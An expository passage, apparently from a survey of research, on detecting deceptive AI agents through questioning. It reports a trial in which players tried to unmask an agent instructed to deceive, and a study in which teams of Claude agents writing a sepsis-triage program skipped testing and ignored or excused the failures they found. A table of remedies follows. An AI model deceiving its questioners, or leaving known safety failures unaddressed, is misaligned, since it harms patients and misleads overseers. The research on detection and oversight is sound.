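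This method is a stronger version of Sakama's search for self-contradiction, because a liar that is consistent within each conversation can still contradict itself across several. The warehouse's owner could use it, but robot B normally couldn't, because B would have to copy A in the middle of their conversation.

People who have only one conversation to judge from do much less well. *RogueAI* (2026) reports a public trial in Italy in which players questioned two agents, one of them instructed to deceive, and tried to identify the deceiver. They were right in 56.6 per cent of 415 sessions, when guessing would give about 50. The deceptive agent tended to give shorter, vaguer and less helpful answers, but players, who had only about four or five questions a session, didn't use this. Detection was also poor in Diplomacy, where the program that flagged lies missed most of them.

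Questioning also depends on an agent choosing to ask, and Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents in teams often don't. They had Claude models write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders.

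The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than a single agent's did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

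Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they found fewer failures. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as somebody else's job. Across all five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. After the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. The same explanation worked less well for the news task.

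They then tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work, with or without a focus on safety | Did not close the gap |
| Every coder is told that it is responsible for safety | Did not close the gap |
| A group chat | Helped some of the stronger models a little |
| A written statement of the safety requirements | Helped a little, but did not increase testing |
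| One coder leads on safety and may change anyone's work | Helped a lot with most models |
| A safety lead and a written statement together | Brought teams back to the level of a single agent |

The combination was also the most reliable remedy for the news task, and it worked best when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals.

None of these agents was trying to deceive its teammates, so the experiments test questioning only indirectly. But they cast some doubt on the assumption in Takahashi and Yokohama's protocol that an agent should always voice a suspicion when it can. Suppose A tells eight robots that its battery is nearly empty. Any of them could check the charger's log, but each may leave it to the other seven. Telling all eight to be vigilant might not help much. On this evidence, the team would do better to give one robot the job of checking and the authority to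 hand the parcel back to A.
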